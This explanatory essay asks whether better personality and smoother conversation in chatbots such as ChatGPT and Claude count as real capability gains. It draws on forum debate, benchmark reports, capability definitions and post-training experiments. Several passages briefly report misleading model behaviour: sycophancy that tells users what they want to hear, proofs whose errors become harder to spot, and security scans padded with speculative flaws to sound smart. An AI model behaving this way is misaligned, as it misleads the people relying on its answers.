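# Whether better personality and smoother conversation count as capability gains in chatbots

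## What the dispute is about

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Two widely used ones, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, each run on a large language model, a neural network that produces text a piece at a time. The companies replace or update these models every few months, and people who try a new version often say that it feels smarter than the last. The dispute is about why it feels that way. The new model may be more capable, meaning for now that it can do things the old one could not, or it may have much the same abilities and a warmer, clearer, more agreeable way of talking. Forecasters of AI progress and anyone deciding whether to trust a chatbot with real work need to know which.

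Thane Ruthenis, who does theoretical research on AI agents, took the sceptical side in *A Bear Case* (2025), an essay he posted on the forum LessWrong. The essay predicts that current methods will not produce AI that matches people in every area. In one short passage, he wrote that the "vibe check", in which someone chats with a new model and judges it by feel, is "easily gameable by making it have a better personality". His first example was an autumn 2024 update to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which users nicknamed 3.5.1 or 3.6. He guessed that people loved it mostly because it was more pleasant to talk to than OpenAI's corporate-sounding models. After a later update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, users reported that it "feels much smarter", though as far as he could tell OpenAI had only improved its personality. He also cited Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds.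 Its summaries first struck him as dense and intelligent, but he later decided that most of it was "AI slop" (fluent text with little in it), and the effect wore off.

Ruthenis posted the essay on 5 March 2025. Within a week, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) copied the passage to his blog, where it reached readers who had never visited the forum.

Ruthenis's two examples about model updates are an outsider's guesses, since he did not know what either company had changed in training, and one update can alter both a model's manner and its abilities. Deep Research is a better example because he could compare his own earlier and later reactions to it. When a commenter on *A Bear Case* asked what he meant by "slop", he explained that he normally skims chatbot text because it spends many words on few ideas. Deep Research had seemed different, with substance in every sentence, until he got used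 to its phrasing. If the tool stayed the same over those weeks, his impression of it changed without any change in its abilities. But this is one reader's experience, and another commenter, who used Deep Research regularly, rejected the word "slop" and found its synthesis and citations notably better than the usual output.

Ruthenis also thought chatbots seem clever for a reason unrelated to charm, which he called eisegesis, or reading one's own meaning into a text. A person brainstorming with a chatbot picks out the sensible suggestions, ignores the rest and works out how they connect, then credits the chatbot with the result.

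The longest answer came from a commenter who had tried language models on their own mathematical research every few months. From 2022 to 2024 the models were useless for it, with unproductive conversations and fake proofs. Claude 3.7 was the first model that could take in a pile of the commenter's notes and answer questions about them with reasonable accuracy. Picking up an old project had taken anywhere from a day to a week of rereading, and the new model cut that time dramatically. With Claude 4, the commenter asked for definitions, assumptions, a theorem and a proof, all built from the notes. The model eventually went wrong, but the parts already clear in the notes were usually correct, and sometimes so were a step or two beyond them. The commenter argued that a better personality could not explain any of this. The commenter found it more plausible that users were reading their own meaning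 into the output, but said this could not account for the number of correct formulas.

This is better evidence than a general impression, because an answer about someone's notes is right or wrong and the person who wrote the notes can tell which. It is still informal. The commenter admitted that they had not tested the models systematically, and that their task may have become clearer and their notes better. Ruthenis asked whether the commenter had simply become better at using the models, which could explain part of the improvement over the years. That explanation fits less well with the commenter's belief that the workflow needed Claude 4 Opus and that the smaller Sonnet models, including one from the same generation, were not capable enough.

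Ruthenis then conceded part of the point. He wrote that he had meant "immediate visceral impressions" of a new release, not careful investigation. He had himself noticed that Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3 avoided mistakes that Sonnet 4 made about research papers. The commenter in turn admitted to being swayed by text that sounds smart, and suggested that people who bring the same demanding work to each new model are much harder to fool. The two still disagreed about how far such gains would go. Ruthenis thought models were improving much faster at answering questions about a document than at proving theorems or choosing research directions.

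Many reports fall between a general impression and a test. *Time to Welcome Claude 3.7*, a collection of reactions to that release, quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who used Anthropic's coding tool on his own notes to turn his comments on a guest's book into interview questions. He called it "super powerful". His use is close to the mathematician's, but this is an early reaction to a preview, with no account of how many of the questions were good.

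Dean Valentine (2025), in *On Recent AI Model Progress*, argued that test scores were misleading, as impressions can be. Since June 2024, Valentine and three friends had been building a product that uses language models to search large codebases for security holes. When they replaced GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in parts of it, their results on a private benchmark jumped immediately. They then tried nearly every major release whose developer claimed an improvement. The 3.6 update brought a minor improvement and Claude 3.7 a smaller one. No other release made a significant difference, including OpenAI's new models that reason at length before answering, even though published scores kept rising. Other founders of AI start-ups told him they had seen the same pattern with their own products.

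In *Even Optimists Say Recent AI Progress Feels Mostly Like Bullshit*, Romero (2025) took the argument to be about a huge gap between benchmark gains and real-world competence. Valentine suspected the companies of some cheating but did not think it explained everything. He pointed out that most benchmarks resemble school exams, with short, self-contained puzzles, whereas a job requires someone to remember what happened half an hour ago.

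Valentine's post deserves some weight because his benchmark had already registered one large improvement, so it could have shown another. But it covers only one product, up to March 2025, and Valentine worried that his scanner's design might be holding the newer models back. Ruthenis guessed that the 3.6 update was popular because of its personality, and Valentine saw only a minor improvement from it. That fits Ruthenis's guess, though results on one hard task can't rule out larger gains elsewhere. Valentine accepted that models might have become both more fun to talk to and better at exams, but he denied that either change had made them more useful to his customers.

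### How a chatbot is built

Developers first create a **base model** by running an enormous quantity of text through a neural network. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A training procedure then adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. The procedure lowers the average of −log p(next token | all the tokens before it). The network learns subjects such as chemistry and grammar to the extent that they help with prediction, without being taught them separately.

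A base model makes a poor assistant. It may follow a question with four more, as an exam paper would. It has no settled manner, and can write like a patient teacher or a rude stranger on a forum depending on the preceding text.

**Post-training** turns this into a product. Developers first train the model on example conversations. Then they show people pairs of answers to the same request and ask them to pick the better one. The developers use many such choices to fit a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score r. A common version sets the scores so that the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a one-point lead for A means about a 73% chance. The developers then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher.

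Charm is hard to separate from ability because the score r is a single number. Raters may prefer an answer because it is correct, friendly or neatly laid out. Each of these raises r, and the formula does not distinguish between them.

Anthropic says it trains Claude first on word prediction, then with human feedback and a technique it calls Constitutional AI, in which written principles guide the training. With the autumn 2024 update of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it added a principle encouraging respect for disability rights. Anthropic therefore changed the model's intended character in that update, though not obviously in a way that would make more people like it.

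Developers also train newer models on tasks with checkable answers. *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate from 2025, explains why this matters. Text prediction can teach a model roughly what appears often in human writing. Human ratings can improve on that only as far as raters can tell good answers from bad, and raters often work in a hurry. When a mathematics problem has a known answer, developers can have the model write out long chains of reasoning and train it on those that reach that answer. Abram, one of the two debaters, nevertheless found that when he asked for proofs of new theorems, the basic errors persisted from version to version and "just get harder to spot". A reader judging by impression would therefore rate the newer proofs as better. Abram blamed training that pushes models to satisfy the request even when the honest answer is "I don't know".

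A chatbot's weights are fixed by the time the public uses it, but the company can still change its behaviour with a **system prompt**, a set of instructions placed before the user's first message. Rewriting the prompt takes minutes and can make a model terser or more cheerful the same day. The prompt doesn't have to define the model's whole character, though. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes the character the company wants Claude to have, is over 35,000 tokens long. Willison noted that this is more than ten times the length of the published system prompt for Claude Opus 4.5.

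**Memory** is also added from outside the model. A commenter under *A Bear Case* said models are weak at long tasks because their weights are frozen, so unlike people they learn nothing while they work. A chatbot's only record of a conversation is the text in its context window, the amount of text it can process at once. A product can carry information about a user across conversations by saving notes and inserting them into later ones, and the same model then seems to know the user far better than it did a week earlier. Whether to call that intelligence is partly a matter of taste. *My AI Predictions for 2027* forecasts a boom in companion chatbots thanks to more natural voices and better memory, but counts neither as a gain in intelligence.

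### Personality, coherence and reliability

One commenter on Ruthenis's essay objected that more coherent and predictable models are more intelligent, even if their raw problem-solving has barely improved. Another answered that better personality is a real gain but probably a one-off. The first comment was about conversational coherence and the second about personality. Personality is the stable manner of a chatbot's replies, including how warm, funny or direct it is and how readily it disagrees. Conversational coherence is keeping facts, instructions and purpose consistent from one turn to the next. For example, if a user mentions a nut allergy and asks for a dessert forty messages later, a coherent chatbot gives a recipe without almonds.

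Reliability is how consistently a system succeeds when someone repeats the same task or a similar one. Suppose two chatbots each solve half of a hundred problems on average. One solves the same fifty every time, while the other has a 50% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. Only the first can be trusted to work unsupervised on the problems it is known to solve. Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Benedikt Ströbl discuss this "capability-reliability gap" in *Is AI progress slowing down?* In a passage quoted by Willison (2024), they give the example of a food delivery app that works only 80% of the time. If a job takes five steps and each independently succeeds 80% of the time, the whole job succeeds about one time in three. The three writers add that the methods for raising reliability often differ from those for raising capability, and vary with the application.

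A company can change all three properties, but the effects differ by stage:

| Stage | Personality | Coherence | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Many possible manners, none settled | Basic ability to use earlier text | Rough limits on which tasks can succeed at all |
| Post-training on human ratings | Main source of a settled character | Practice in following instructions over several turns | Up if raters catch errors, down if they reward pleasing ones |
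| Training on checkable tasks | Mostly a side effect | Longer reasoning that stays on the problem | Higher success on tasks similar to those in training |
| System prompt | Quick changes of tone | Standing instructions at the start of every conversation | Some help, if the model follows the instructions |
| Memory | Replies that suit a known user | Facts carried from one conversation to another | Fewer failures from missing background, but wrong notes persist |

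Personality, coherence and reliability also take different amounts of effort to observe. People notice personality within a few messages. Coherence shows only in a long conversation, and reliability shows only when someone runs the same task repeatedly, which hardly anyone does while trying out a new chatbot. A quick, informal test therefore mostly reveals personality.

The properties affect one another. Valentine needed his scanner to report only security holes that affected live software, preferably software that outsiders could reach over the internet. He fully explained this to the models, but they still listed speculative problems, labelled as "potential". He guessed that training rewards models for sounding smart in conversation, and pointing out a possible flaw sounds smarter than calling the code fine. This is a small annoyance in a chat, but in a scanner it gave overworked security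 engineers more alerts to sift through, for problems that might have no impact.

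## When an improvement counts as a gain in capability

Suppose a developer trained away the habit that annoyed Valentine's customers, so that the new model finds the same security holes as the old one but no longer pads its reports with speculative ones. Whether the new model is more capable depends on what "capable" means, and people use the word in at least three ways.

On the **best-elicitation view**, a model's capability is whatever someone can get it to do with the best prompts, tools and settings. If a better prompt would have stopped the old model from listing doubtful holes, the old model already had the ability, and the new one only has better default behavior. On the **ordinary-use view**, capability is what the product reliably does for the people who use it. Valentine explained what he wanted and didn't get it, so a model that complied would be more capable. On the **conversational-skill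 view**, working out what an overworked security engineer needs to read is itself a difficult task, and the new model does it better.

### Knowledge and behaviour

Cognitive scientists had a similar problem long before chatbots. They handle it by distinguishing competence, which is what a system knows, from performance, which is what it does when prompted to use that knowledge (Firestone, 2020, *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*). A native English speaker may say "I swimmed yesterday" by accident despite knowing how to conjugate "swim", or may get lost in a sentence with several nested clauses because working memory runs out. But an English speaker who can't follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks the knowledge itself.

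Behaviour alone often doesn't show which kind of failure has occurred. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they had no idea that things fall. Psychologists tested this by showing infants puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated in the air. The infants stared longer at the floating objects, apparently surprised. They already knew something about gravity, but poor control of their hands had hidden it.

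Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised near English speakers don't learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers raised a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky among people and taught him American Sign Language, which avoids that obstacle. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

Firestone, writing mainly about machines that classify images, argues that fair comparisons between minds have to allow for obstacles of this sort. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the distinction to language models. The distinction also applies to two versions of one chatbot. If the old version fails at a task and the new one succeeds, the developer may have added an ability or removed an obstacle to using one the chatbot already had. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls a capability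 latent if it can be brought out by prompting or by steering (adjusting the model's internal activity while it runs), and absent if the model needs training to acquire it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner called the removal of such obstacles "unhobbling" in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that models learn impressive raw abilities in training but are "hobbled in all sorts of dumb ways". His remedies include training on human ratings, having the model write out its reasoning before it answers, giving it tools, and adding scaffolding, which is software that organises its work on longer tasks. He counted gains from unhobbling separately from those due to larger training runs and more efficient algorithms, and unhobbling played a large part in his forecasts.

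Improvements to a chatbot can differ in kind. Human ratings may draw out a clear explanation that the model could already have written. A web browser lets the model report facts that it never learned. Connecting the browser can leave the model's weights unchanged, but it lets the whole system do something new. Describing both improvements as the release of a hidden ability would be misleading.

### A definition with reliability built in

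In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) try to define what it means for a model to have an ability. They begin with a crude test, which a model passes by answering one question correctly. Their running example is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. If he judges one vase correctly, he may have guessed. They also imagine a program called UNIFORM, which picks every token at random. It has some chance of producing any answer a language model could, including a correct proof, yet hardly anyone would say that it can do mathematics. Evidence of ability therefore has to include reliable success over a range of questions.

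But a reliable record under one set of conditions isn't enough to judge by either. Kevin might fail because the room is dark, and a model might fail because of its prompt or the procedure that selects its next token. Harding and Sharadin think that people who build models mostly work with the idea that a model has an ability if it reliably succeeds under at least some conditions. This is close to the best-elicitation view.

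Another problem they find with it is that success can be a coincidence. Kevin may be sorting the vases by how worn they look, in a collection where the forgeries happen to be the worn ones. Suppose a user tells a chatbot to answer "57" whatever the question and then asks for 23 + 34. The correct answer is no evidence that the chatbot can add. BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether one statement follows from others, but researchers found that three simple rules explained much of its success. One was to accept any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. When the researchers wrote questions on which these rules gave the wrong answer, BERT did worse.

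Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition. In their definition, model M can do task X if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which this holds reliably across the questions that test X:

*If the best explanation of M's output is that it is directed at doing X, then M succeeds at X.*

They use "trying" as shorthand for the first half, without claiming that models have intentions. An evaluator checks for it by changing the question. The answer should change when 23 is replaced with 24, but not when "What is 23 + 34?" is reworded as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" An output that fails either check doesn't count as an attempt at addition, and the evaluator discards it. The evaluator runs many questions under several sets of conditions and looks for one set in which the model reliably succeeds on the remaining attempts. The evidence is weak if few attempts remain.

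The definition requires a model to be reliable across questions but not across prompts. Suppose a model solves 95 of 100 algebra problems when a specialist supplies an odd-looking prompt, but only 10 with any prompt an ordinary person would write. As long as the 95 are genuine attempts, the model can do algebra. A later version that solves 95 for everyone would be far more useful, but it wouldn't have gained the ability to do algebra.

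Harding and Sharadin similarly think that, for most abilities, training on human ratings changes how often a model tries to do something but not its chance of success when it tries. Their main example is hate speech. A model trained to avoid it produces much less, but the right prompt or a little further training can bring it back. The same reasoning fits charm fairly well, since a base model can already sound patient and post-training makes that its usual manner.

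This argument depends on the model still being able to use the ability. Harding and Sharadin consider a model whose training worked so well that no prompt could ever make it try to produce hate speech. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but most people would say it had lost the ability. One repair, which they take from earlier work on human abilities, is to require that some action leading to success be practically available. For a language model, they measure availability by how likely the model is to produce text that counts as that action. Their definition was meant to separate what a model can do from what it tends to do, but this repair makes what it can do depend partly on what it tends to do.

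The best-elicitation view is also hard to apply in practice, because nobody knows when they have found the best prompt. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, recommend treating any measurement of a model's dangerous capabilities as a lower bound, because later techniques may get more out of it. This is sensible for safety, but in an argument about personality it lets a sceptic answer every improvement by claiming that the right prompt would have got the same result from the old model. Nobody can try every prompt, so that claim is almost impossible to refute, and it deserves belief only when someone produces the prompt.

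Even then, the prompt may have contributed to the result. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) offers a way to check this for models that handle images as well as text. It breaks a task into steps and tests the model on a later step under different conditions. "Natural capability" is the success rate with no help, and "intrinsic capability" is the rate when the evaluator supplies correct answers to the earlier steps. Suppose a model succeeds 40% of the time alone and 90% with help. It is good at the later step, but a user who has to supply the earlier answers is doing part of the task. A new chatbot that scores 90% alone has gained capability, but the gain would not show in a comparison where the old model had those answers in its prompt.

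### What ordinary users get

Someone choosing a chatbot for real work usually cares more about how it performs in ordinary use. Harding and Sharadin allow for this view by distinguishing a general ability from one that is specific to a setting. To test a setting-specific ability, an evaluator fixes everything that users can't change and uses the kinds of questions and prompts they would write. An auctioneer could sensibly employ Kevin to spot forgeries among vases he has memorised, even if he would be hopeless with any others. Conversely, a filter that blocked every harmful answer would prevent the product from giving one, although the model inside could still write it.

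Some recent definitions of capability are based on consistency. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test questions. A single failure doesn't show that an ability is missing, because it may result from chance, ambiguous wording or software that misreads the answer. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks into three groups by the probability that a model solves them: those it has practically no chance of solving, those it sometimes solves by luck, and those it solves with at least some chosen probability. The last group counts as a stable capability.

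If the old model solves a problem 2% of the time and the new one solves it 90% of the time, calling the new model merely steadier would understate the change. Someone who asked the old model a hundred times would get about two correct answers and, unless the answers were easy to check, wouldn't know which they were. Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, the improvement is also a new ability if no prompt raises the old model's rate. Reliability and charm both make a product nicer to use, but a large enough increase in reliability can count as a capability gain under the best-elicitation view as well as the ordinary-use one.

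Judging capability by ordinary use is a problem because the result depends on much besides the model. By that standard, a chatbot becomes more capable when its company removes a filter or when users learn to write better prompts, which is what Ruthenis suspected in the mathematician's case. Even formatting can matter. Harding and Sharadin mention a study in which GPT-4 seemed to get worse at a coding task after an update because the model had changed how it laid out its code, and the test marked answers wrong for the new layout. That change makes almost no difference to someone who reads the code and copies it, but it could break a product that feeds the answers straight into other software.

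Part of this disagreement disappears when people say whose ability they mean. Harding and Sharadin separate "the model can do X" from "a user can do X with the model", and note that an inexperienced programmer might create malware with the help of a model that couldn't create it alone. A friendlier explanation can help a user do more without changing what the model can do by itself. That is a real improvement even if the older model contained the same facts, but it isn't evidence that the newer model can solve harder problems by itself.

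### Conversation as a skill

Conversation can be part of a task, although the argument so far has treated it as separate. Explaining something well requires estimating what the listener knows, and a good teacher notices a misunderstanding before the student can describe it. *Improving Teamwork Competencies in Human-Machine Teams* (2021) treats communication, coordination and adaptability as competencies that help teams be effective whatever their task. If that is right, a chatbot that has learned when to ask a clarifying question is more capable in the same sense as one that has learned algebra. The paper adds that machines may not need every human social competence to be good teammates, so this is not an argument for making chatbots more human in every respect.

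Harding and Sharadin's check for whether a model is trying suggests a way to separate this skill from a pleasant manner, though they don't apply it to conversation. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how a fixed-rate mortgage works. If she adds that she is a banker, the explanation should become shorter and more technical. If she gives her name as Anna instead of Maria, it should stay much the same. A chatbot that calls every question excellent and gives everyone the same explanation is friendly, but it doesn't adapt its answer to the person asking. The check is harder to use in longer conversations, where almost any remark might reasonably change the reply. Harding and Sharadin admit this limitation for some tasks.

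The conversational-skill view establishes less than its supporters may want, because a chatbot can be good at conversation and bad at nearly everything else. People tend to infer broader ability from good conversation. Inframethodology's blog post *Performance and Competence* summarises a warning about this from the roboticist Rodney Brooks. When a person performs one sophisticated task, we can reasonably assume they can perform many others, but Brooks argues that this inference fails for machines. If he is right, a chatbot's improved conversation may be a real gain and still lead users to expect improvements elsewhere that nobody has made.

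Conversation also takes more than fluent language. For *Comparing Human Ability with Generative AI*, researchers asked journalism and communication students how they compared themselves with AI. One student had spent two and a half hours on a news story, while the AI produced three well-organised versions in seconds. The student conceded that the AI was better at standardised news writing. But when success depended on relationships or knowledge of a particular community, the students did not necessarily take fluent writing as evidence that the AI communicated better than they did. The students' judgements don't measure how well the AI communicated, but they suggest that people who know the work can distinguish polish from skill.

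Scoring the skill is a harder problem. Harding and Sharadin list writing beautiful poetry among the abilities that may never have a widely accepted benchmark, because judging it is partly subjective. The same is true of conversation, where the judge is also often the person the chatbot is talking to. A chatbot with a very accurate model of its user could use it to correct a misunderstanding or to say what the user wants to hear, and the user might rate both highly. Such sycophancy can take skill, but few people would knowingly ask a chatbot for it.

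### How much computing power a gain is worth

It is difficult to tell from a chatbot's higher scores how much it has improved, because ten points on a mathematics test and ten points on a knowledge test may represent very different amounts of progress. Davidson and colleagues convert such gains into training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. They estimate how much more compute the unimproved model would have needed to reach the same score.

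Researchers train a model with an amount of compute C. They then improve it, for instance by training it further on human ratings, and measure its new score. From this they estimate C′, the compute that would have produced the same score without the improvement. The **compute-equivalent gain** is C′ divided by C. A value of 5 means the improvement raised the score as much as training with five times the compute would have, and a value of 1 means it had no effect on the score.

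A simple way to calculate compute-equivalent gain assumes that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, s, to a model's score. If post-training adds g points, the compute-equivalent gain is 10^(g/s). In an invented example, ten times the compute adds 20 points on a science test, and post-training adds 10. The gain is then 10^(10/20), or about 3.2 times the compute. Because the score rises with the logarithm of compute, each 3.2-fold increase adds 10 points, and two of them make about a tenfold increase.

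The same post-training could have very different values on other tests:

| Invented test | Points from ten times the compute | Points from post-training | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 20 | 10 | about 3.2 |
| Mathematics | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| Preference votes | 4 | 16 | 10,000 |

A chatbot can win far more votes without getting any better at mathematics, so how large the advance looks depends on which measure one looks at. Davidson and colleagues found that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human ratings, gained a factor of more than 3,900 on preference ratings but nothing on many standard language tests. They warned that the larger number was too optimistic, because OpenAI had trained the model directly for what raters preferred.

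The figure for votes in the table is so large partly because extra compute adds few votes in this example. Matching the 16-point gain would therefore take a huge amount of compute. If ten times the compute added 2 points instead of 4, the figure would rise from 10,000 to 100 million, even though post-training had won no more votes. Davidson and colleagues likewise warn that a high value may mean only that more compute doesn't help on that test. The ratio also means little when an improvement lets a model do something, such as browse the web, that no model of any size could do without it.

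Davidson and colleagues' estimates are rough because they ran no experiments and took their data from other papers. In one case, researchers had trained a model to check mathematical solutions, with people marking every step of the reasoning instead of only the final answer. This raised the score by about 8 points. A model with roughly 200 times the compute scored 20 points higher, so Davidson and colleagues calculated that the technique was worth 200^(8/20), or about 8, times the compute. Another of their estimates for mathematics was 1.2 million, and they called some of these figures implausibly high. They were more confident that most of the techniques they surveyed were worth more than five times the compute on some benchmark. The extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

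Many of these gains were also narrow. Toolformer, a model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, had a more than 20-fold gain on mathematics and factual questions but no significant gain in translation, even though one of its tools was a translator.

A compute-equivalent gain also depends on how well someone prompted the old model. Asking a model to reason step by step needs no new training, yet Davidson and colleagues estimated that it improved results on some mathematics problems as much as using about nine times the compute, though they found smaller gains with more recent models. In the invented science example, suppose a better prompt would have given the old model 6 of the 10 points. Post-training then accounts for the other 4, and its gain falls from 3.2 to about 1.6.

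### Four tests

The following four tests combine the arguments above and can be applied to any claim that a new chatbot is more capable. None of the authors cited above proposes these tests.

1. *Does the gain survive restyling the answers?* An evaluator can rewrite both chatbots' answers to the same length, layout and tone, without adding or correcting anything, and ask people to compare them again. If the preference disappears, it was probably a preference for style. This test is unfair to a chatbot whose improvement lies in explaining things, because the rewriting may remove the explanation.

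2. *Does it exceed what good prompting got from the old model?* Each model should get the prompt that suits it best, as Harding and Sharadin recommend, since a prompt written for the new one may handicap the old. The evaluator should also spend similar effort on both. A failed search for a better prompt doesn't prove that none exists, but it shifts the burden to whoever says it does.

3. *Does it appear on tasks whose scoring doesn't depend on a reader's impression?* Examples are a program that has to run and a calculation with a known answer. The questions need to be new, or the model may have memorised them, and the scoring has to ignore harmless changes of layout.

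4. *Do users achieve more?* The evaluator gives people the old or the new chatbot at random and measures what they produce or learn. Their satisfaction is a separate result. Random assignment keeps the users' own growing skill out of the comparison.

The tests can give different results. If users achieve more with the new model, but a good prompt gets the same result from the old one, the company has improved the product without extending what the model could do. If scores rise on new problems but users achieve no more, the model may have gained an ability that they don't need or can't use. If people prefer the new chatbot but it fails all four tests, there is little reason to call it more capable.

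The imagined security scanner has a fairly good claim to count as a gain in capability. Restyling the old model's report would not remove the new scanner's advantage, because the report would still include the doubtful holes. Valentine's prompts had failed to remove them, though someone else's might have worked. Anyone can count false alarms by checking whether each reported hole affects live software. A trial would be needed to find out whether engineers would fix more holes with the new scanner.

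## Experiments that retrain a model's style

A single update can change both how a chatbot talks and what it can do, so researchers get clearer evidence by changing one model's style and giving it the same tests before and after.

### InstructGPT and the imitators

OpenAI's InstructGPT is the best-known early case. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3, a base model available in several sizes, on example answers and rankings from about 40 contractors. Human judges preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion weights, the judges chose InstructGPT about 85% of the time. Giving GPT-3 a prompt with a few worked examples cut that to 71%, so part of the advantage didn't require retraining.

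People's preference for the small model doesn't mean that it knew more than the large one. Like other base models, GPT-3 often continued a request instead of carrying it out, so people preferred a model that tried to help. But the retraining changed more than InstructGPT's style. When a task required it to stick to a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3. It also got worse at some reading and translation tests, though OpenAI recovered most of that loss by mixing ordinary text prediction back into the training.

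A year later, programmers were training small, freely available models on ChatGPT's answers and announcing that these copies were nearly as good as the original. The makers of one copy, Vicuna, claimed it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) built their own copies to test such claims. They used GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights, and two versions of Meta's LLaMA, with 7 billion and 13 billion. They trained these models on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from conversations that users had posted online.

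About 70 crowdworkers then compared answers from a copy and from ChatGPT on 255 requests, without knowing which was which. They rated roughly 70% of the copy's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. The researchers were surprised by how good the copies seemed, until they tested them on facts. These are the scores on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions about subjects covered by Wikipedia:

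| Model | Before imitation | After training on general ChatGPT answers | After training on short factual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |
| ChatGPT, for comparison | 31 | – | – |

The general copies didn't improve on tests of broad knowledge or programming either. More imitation data didn't raise their test scores, and the crowdworkers' ratings soon stopped rising. A larger base model improved both the ratings and the test scores.

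The copies learned ChatGPT's style very well. When ChatGPT answered with a list, plain LLaMA also did so 13% of the time and the most heavily trained copy 81%, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. GPT-4 judged the tone authoritative in 57% of LLaMA's answers and 98% of the copy's. In one example, ChatGPT and the copy each explained how two machine-learning methods differ, using an overview, a list and a summary, but ChatGPT's answer was mostly right while the copy's was completely wrong.

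The crowdworkers had no special expertise, so specialists might have caught more errors. The researchers had left out programming requests because crowdworkers couldn't judge them reliably. The drop on Natural Questions may also exaggerate the loss of knowledge, because that test accepts only exact matches with the reference answer, and a copy that has learned to reply in paragraphs can lose points for correct answers. The last column of the table partly supports this reading, since the 6,000 practice answers behind it were only a few words long. It also shows that imitation can raise a factual score when the training resembles the test.

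*InterviewSim* (2026) found a similar split using real people in place of ChatGPT. The researchers trained separate versions of an 8-billion-weight model to answer as each of 100 people, using about 1,375 questions and answers from that person's interviews. They compared these versions with the original model given 100 of the person's answers in its prompt. The trained versions matched the person's personality slightly better (77.8% against 74.8%) but had a higher contradiction rate (16.6% against 13.8%). These differences are small, but they fit the idea that a little retraining teaches a model how someone talks more readily than what that person knows.

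### Whether post-training teaches only style

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its ability from learning to predict text, and that modest later training mostly helps it use that ability. *LIMA* (Zhou et al., 2023) calls a strong version of this idea the **superficial alignment hypothesis**. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities before post-training, which then teaches it the format and style to use with people. If that is right, most of what users notice after a change in post-training is a difference in format and style.

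Zhou and colleagues' main evidence was a model they trained on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. According to an expert's summary in *OpenScholar* (2024), people judged its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time and preferred GPT-4's the other 57%. That is a strong result for so few examples, but it is a measure of human preference, on which Gudibande's copies had also done well.

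Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, got a base model to follow instructions about as well as some post-trained models. They did this without retraining it, by putting a short description of a good assistant and a few example exchanges before its input. They also compared base and post-trained models token by token. Both usually ranked the same token first, and where they differed, the tokens were mostly stylistic, such as linking phrases or safety warnings.

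*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* supports the hypothesis too. With the right prompts, base models gave answers that were as similar to post-trained models' answers as those were to each other. But the prompts included rough hints about what the answer should contain, so a user who wrote them would be doing part of the work of answering. An answer can also resemble a post-trained model's without being correct.

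In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) challenged the hypothesis by measuring correctness instead. They trained models from several families on growing numbers of examples. Performance kept rising along a power law, meaning that each doubling of the examples brought a further but smaller gain. If post-training taught only format, performance should have leveled off after a few examples. They also warned that a single preference vote can mislead on reasoning tasks, because an answer may look right without the right reasoning.

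Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the superficial part of alignment in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*. They adjusted only a model's output layer, which turns its internal activity into token probabilities. This was enough to make the model safe and stop it producing toxic text, but it still did worse than the fully post-trained model on mathematics problems and questions that invite common misconceptions.

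Much of this argument turned on what counts as superficial. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed a way to measure it. They ask how much information someone has to add to a model before it reaches a given score. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define the task's complexity as

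C(T_δ | θ) = min { length of P : P scores at least δ on T }

where P is any computer program that can use the model. C is therefore the length, in bits, of the shortest program that reaches the target with the model's help. The program can contain a prompt, a set of training examples or a list of changes to the weights. That puts Zhou's 1,000 examples and Lin's prompt on the same scale. Nobody can calculate the true minimum, so the researchers report the shortest programs they found, and shorter ones may exist.

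The three base models tested solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. A method for reading and solving such problems could not plausibly fit into 545 bytes, so most of the ability must already have been in the base model. A chatbot's score can therefore rise by more than 40 points because someone found the right few instructions, and the best-elicitation view doesn't count that as a new capability.

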